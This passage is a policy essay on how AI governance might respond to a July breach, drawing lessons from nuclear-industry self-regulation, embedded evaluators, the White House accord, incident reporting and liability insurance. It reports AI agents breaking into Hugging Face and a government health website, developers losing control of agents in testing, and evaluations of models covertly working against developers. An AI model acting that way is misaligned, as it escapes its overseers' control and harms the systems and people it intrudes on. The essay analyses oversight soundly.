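AI has critics among its own senior staff, which nuclear power largely lacked. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Fortune (2026). The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI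 race* (2026). Only three General Electric engineers joined the anti-nuclear movement in the 1970s, and they had to resign to do it.

AI's critics don't agree on what they want, however. German farmers, students and Greens had their own disagreements, but they all wanted the reactors shut. The employees want to build the same technology more slowly, while AlgorithmWatch regards talk of extinction as a way for companies to avoid questions about the harm their products do now. Tran, borrowing from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, divides the debate into accelerationists, safetyists and sceptics, and an incident would give the last two groups different things to demand.

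Germany found it easier than Sweden to do without reactors because it had other sources of electricity. Few countries would want to withdraw the AI that offices and programmers already use. Not training a better model is much easier, since customers keep what they have. It is harder for armies and intelligence agencies, which compare their tools with an enemy's, so a Chinese or American government would probably find it harder to stop than a European one.

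The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. Italy's privacy regulator used a similar power on 31 March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of a data leak at ChatGPT eleven days earlier. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, on 28 April, after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check. The Commission's powers would be of less use against an event like the July breach, because they mainly concern models that companies have put on sale, and the model that OpenAI mainly blamed was still in research.

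China's government can do more to redirect AI after an incident. Developers there must test consumer AI products before release, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. The government's response to Fukushima suggests how it might use its authority. It paused approvals of new reactors, then resumed them, and China now builds more reactors than any other country.

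CNAS (2023) argued that Beijing's haste had contributed to disasters before, and it used Chernobyl to show the stakes. If the next serious incident began at a Chinese company, American developers could easily dismiss it as a foreign problem, as American utilities did in 1986. That excuse had some basis then, because the Soviet reactor was visibly different from American ones. It would be weaker for AI if, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects, Chinese models soon match the leading American ones in both abilities and risks.

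### Halt, regulated growth or relocation

An incident that changed the course of AI could lead to three quite different outcomes, which people tend to confuse in both their hopes and their fears.

A halt would mean that nobody trained more capable models for years. The United States and China would have to agree to stop, or each would have to become alarmed enough to stop on its own. Neither looks close to happening. Even Italy and Germany, which met nearly all the conditions for a nuclear halt, halted only their own programmes.

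Slower growth under stricter rules has many more precedents. After Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA grounded the space shuttle for more than two years, rebuilt parts of its safety system, and then flew the shuttle until 2011. China's nuclear pause was similar. For AI, this would probably mean compulsory testing, incident reporting and some official power to delay releases. Hinton wants compulsory tests before release. CNAS asks only for incident reports and tests run in partnership with companies, and it might well see a power to delay releases as the heavy-handed regulation it warns against.

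AI development relocates if the rules bind only some developers. A suspended company's customers would move to its competitors, and if one country stopped, researchers and money would move to another. Italy closed its reactors but kept buying nuclear electricity from its neighbours, which did little harm because French reactors were well run. AI, however, might move to less careful developers. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published any safety test results with their models over the past year, according to Concordia figures in the Jewish World Review column. Open-weight models are the extreme case, since no company is responsible for how people run them.

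Relocation is therefore the worst of the three on most views. For CNAS, the benefits and influence would go to China, and for Hinton, the same risks would remain under someone else's control. Only someone who thinks the risks are small and doesn't mind who profits should be indifferent to it.

Choosing between a halt and regulated growth depends mainly on how likely a true catastrophe is, which cannot be determined from the nuclear record. For nuclear power, it is possible to weigh the lives that unbuilt reactors would have saved against the accidents they would have caused, because even the worst estimates of Chernobyl's harm are limited. But the people most worried about AI think its worst case is the death of everyone.

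A rough calculation shows that the case for slowing AI depends heavily on the estimated risk of catastrophe. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, and a slowdown delayed this by one year. The delay would result in about 15 million more deaths, or 0.2% of the world's population. It would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.2 percentage points. Hinton has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. At the lower figure, a year's delay would only have to reduce the risk from 10% to 9.8%. For someone who puts the total risk at 0.1%, even eliminating it would not justify the delay on these terms. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour waiting, and other disasters that better AI might prevent, which would favour going ahead.

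It also assumes that people use the extra year well. After 1979 American reactors became safer, but utilities ordered no more of them for decades. The safety improvements came from specific changes, which the inquiries could recommend because they could reconstruct the accident almost minute by minute. A pause after an AI incident would achieve much less if nobody could explain why the model had behaved as it did.

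Another drawback of relying on an incident to bring safety is that a recoverable one, like the blackout Hinton hopes would serve as a warning, has to come before anything worse does. Nuclear engineers had such a warning at Three Mile Island, seven years before Chernobyl, and the Soviet operators still didn't learn enough from it.

People who have a proposal ready when the public suddenly demands one will have an advantage, as Italy's anti-nuclear campaigners had after Chernobyl. AI executives seem to understand this. Axios reported that they see no chance of new regulation passing now but are hurrying to educate members of Congress so as to influence the laws Washington turns to after a catastrophe.

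## An industry safety body for AI developers

American utilities founded INPO because an accident at one company's reactor could delay everyone's licences. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI companies are also "hostages of one another" and suggests that they learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. But the danger he describes is mainly a race, in which one company takes risks and its rivals feel they have to follow. Such a race mostly pushes companies to hurry, so it gives them less reason to inspect each other than the utilities had.

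So far the July breach has done little harm to OpenAI's rivals. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone, although Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed similar failures. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singled the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

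### INPO's conditions, applied to AI

| Condition | Utilities after 1979 | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | A few dozen ran reactors | Fewer still, but Chinese and many open-weight developers stay outside |
| Little competition | Most had a regional monopoly | They compete directly and guard their methods |
| Costs passed to customers | Usually | Customers can switch |
| Insurers who care about ratings | Insurers saw INPO's evaluations | No equivalent |
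| A regulator able to close plants | The NRC | None in the United States |

AI developers' only advantage is that there are few of them. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, but AI developers haven't all joined the same arrangements. Google and Meta signed the White House accord on AI safety in September but not the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, where ten other companies promised to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

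INPO's inspection teams include operators on loan from other utilities. Elon Musk has proposed that competing AI developers similarly test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version in 2025, when each tested models the other had already released. Testing unreleased models is much harder. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. An evaluator may need the information a company most wants to hide in order to judge the risk. Utilities had fewer secrets of this kind because they bought their reactors from a handful of manufacturers.

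Antitrust law is another obstacle. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that developers would need a narrow government waiver to coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that people might see them as an attempt to keep out competitors. Somebody has already filed a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center thinks this could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic, because a voluntary statement doesn't bind a court hearing a private lawsuit. But the risk probably depends on what the companies discuss. An agreement to share incident reports should be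 much easier to defend than one to slow development.

Competition also discourages caution. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones in September. A developer that held back a model for four months to fix a safety problem could lose most of its lead over cheaper alternatives. Still, INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, so competition may be a bigger obstacle to founding such a body than to keeping one.

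### What developers have set up

INPO reports its findings on a utility to that utility's executives, the chief executives of other utilities discuss them, and insurers can demand to see them. The existing arrangements for AI are weaker in all three respects.

| Arrangement | Who sees the findings | What happens to a developer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | It doesn't inspect members, so there are none | Nothing |
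| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic, and the public through METR's reports | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI, and the public after redactions | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | A committee of the company's own board | No set penalty |
| Planned standards authority | Undecided | Undecided |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | The state receives incident reports; the public sees the company's safety framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

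Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This resembles how INPO circulates lessons from operating events, but the Forum does not inspect or rate its members.

Embedded evaluators are closer to an inspection team. They work inside a company and study its models during development, whereas outside testers have often seen only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the July breach, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is hard to dispute because the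 breach was mainly caused by an unreleased research model.

Anthropic announced in October that six employees of METR had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

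Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too generous, because bank inspectors answer to a government that can order a bank to change, while Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish its findings. Anthropic does set conditions for independence in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), including that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

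OpenAI's version is narrower. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks vary:

- Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed.
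- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

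The most serious complaint is about contact with staff. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

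Managers at Peach Bottom told INPO much less than the company's own witnesses described, and an evaluator that depends on conversations the company approves could be misled in the same way. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work. It has also fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the July breach, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

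But the terms have improved since the summer. When METR and Redwood Research tested an early version in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the new agreement, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

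### The White House accord and a standards authority

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). They agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

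The board committee may be the most useful part. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism had its greatest effect when Zack Pate took it past the executives to the board. But Pate didn't work for the company, and the NRC had already shut the plant. An auditor under the accord has neither advantage, and is hired by the company it audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing.

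The companies had no timetable until they met administration officials on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These are reasonable first steps, but they only set up the controls, and nobody has said what a company must do if its auditor finds a serious fault. A separate federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

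Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body that would look more like INPO. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on common standards, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that their model was the American brokers' self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that can fine brokers or expel them from the business. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies want to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would lack both the compulsory membership and the federal oversight that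 give FINRA most of its power.

According to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the plans include rules for reporting safety incidents, support for outside testing before release, and accreditation of auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. They didn't expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers at first, and some people in the industry worry that the authority would become a barrier to smaller competitors. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR. She is well qualified, but if she were appointed, the authority might be accrediting her own organisation.

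### Reporting incidents to government

Owners of American reactors must telephone the NRC within hours of a serious event and usually send a written report within 60 days, which the agency publishes. The United States has no comparable national rule for AI. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, investigators learned by subpoena of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. That gap is probably the best argument for making reports compulsory.

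California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But the definition of a loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, and another clause on models that deceive their developers excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The July breach might not have qualified under either. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require an independent audit. Its strongest provision may be that the state can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework.

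Bonta's case relies instead on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Each defendant would also pay $2,500 for each proven violation, which is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of them. A court order could matter much more, since it would be the closest thing so far in American AI regulation to an NRC instruction.

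After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, Australian ministers announced on 10 November that they would legislate for rapid incident notification, independent evaluation and a regulator with significant penalties. A review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report near misses. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government didn't say in its announcement whether it would limit the use of information in these reports. Without some limit, lawyers will probably advise companies to report as little as possible. But too much secrecy would keep other developers from learning about near misses, which they need to hear about, as other reactor owners should have heard about Davis-Besse in 1977.

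### Insurance and liability

The economic incentives behind INPO came partly from insurance. Reactor owners share liability under the Price-Anderson Act and must also buy as much private cover as they can get from insurers, who send engineers to inspect plants, as Reddy explains in a short essay on lessons from the nuclear industry. The shared liability pool is now worth around $16 billion.

Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), wants a similar system for frontier AI. It would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and the developer's liability would be:

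- strict, so that victims would not have to prove negligence;
- exclusive, so that the developer would pay, rather than its suppliers or the customer using the model;
- limited to a fixed sum, so that insurers could afford to cover it.

Trout would also make insurance compulsory. If any major disaster would bankrupt a company, the company has little financial reason to prevent the worst ones, because it can't lose more than it has. An insurer that must pay the claims has a reason to model the risks, monitor the developer and press for stricter rules. Trout does not see insurance as a substitute for regulation.

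The usual objection is that harm is hard to trace to a developer, since a model might contribute to a biological attack through several people and other tools. Reddy thinks AI would need transparency rules, so that investigators could reconstruct events, and legal presumptions in favour of victims. Some harms are much easier to trace than others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own systems, and the company announced its responsibility about a week after the attack ended. If criminals had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no record of what they did.

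Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Reddy contrasts this with nuclear insurers, who could learn from stable designs and past incidents. But nuclear insurers had little to learn from when Congress created the system in 1957, because the country had no real experience of commercial reactors. Private insurers then offered only $60 million of cover per reactor, and the government promised another $500 million. Lack of experience therefore didn't prevent insurance, but it left the government providing almost 90% of the cover.

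The limit and the exclusivity raise questions of fairness. A limit leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any loss above it, and Hinton and Amodei worry most about losses that large. Exclusive liability could excuse a customer who used a model recklessly. King Charles's voluntary principles for AI, launched on 4 December with executives from several leading developers present, take a different approach. They call for developers and the companies that deploy their models to share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Sharing responsibility is probably fairer in ordinary cases, but it would give insurers and courts more to argue about after a large incident.

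### A quick response or a way to put off law

Self-regulation has been faster than legislation. METR was inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, while Congress still hasn't passed a safety bill. Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company says it has patched. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that companies can change voluntary controls as the technology changes and choose auditors without waiting for the government to license them. It also argues that the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise. That is possible, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken promises as loose as those in the accord.

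The first argument against an industry safety body is that, whatever the companies intended, the Trump administration has used self-regulation as a reason to delay regulation. Officials had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to 李. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. When an accord followed, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

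The charge of delay fits some companies better than others. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies repeated their calls for stricter rules on 30 November. Critics suspect their motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine but that the companies also have commercial positions to defend against cheaper rivals. This is a good reason not to let them write the rules alone, but it is not a reason to do without rules.

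The utilities had less room to use INPO as an alternative to regulation, because the NRC had already stopped issuing licences by the time they founded it. AI developers are setting up their own controls before a comparable regulator exists. The accord leaves open the possibility of its steps later becoming law. Companies that want legislation could show they mean it by asking Congress to start with the outside audits they have already accepted.
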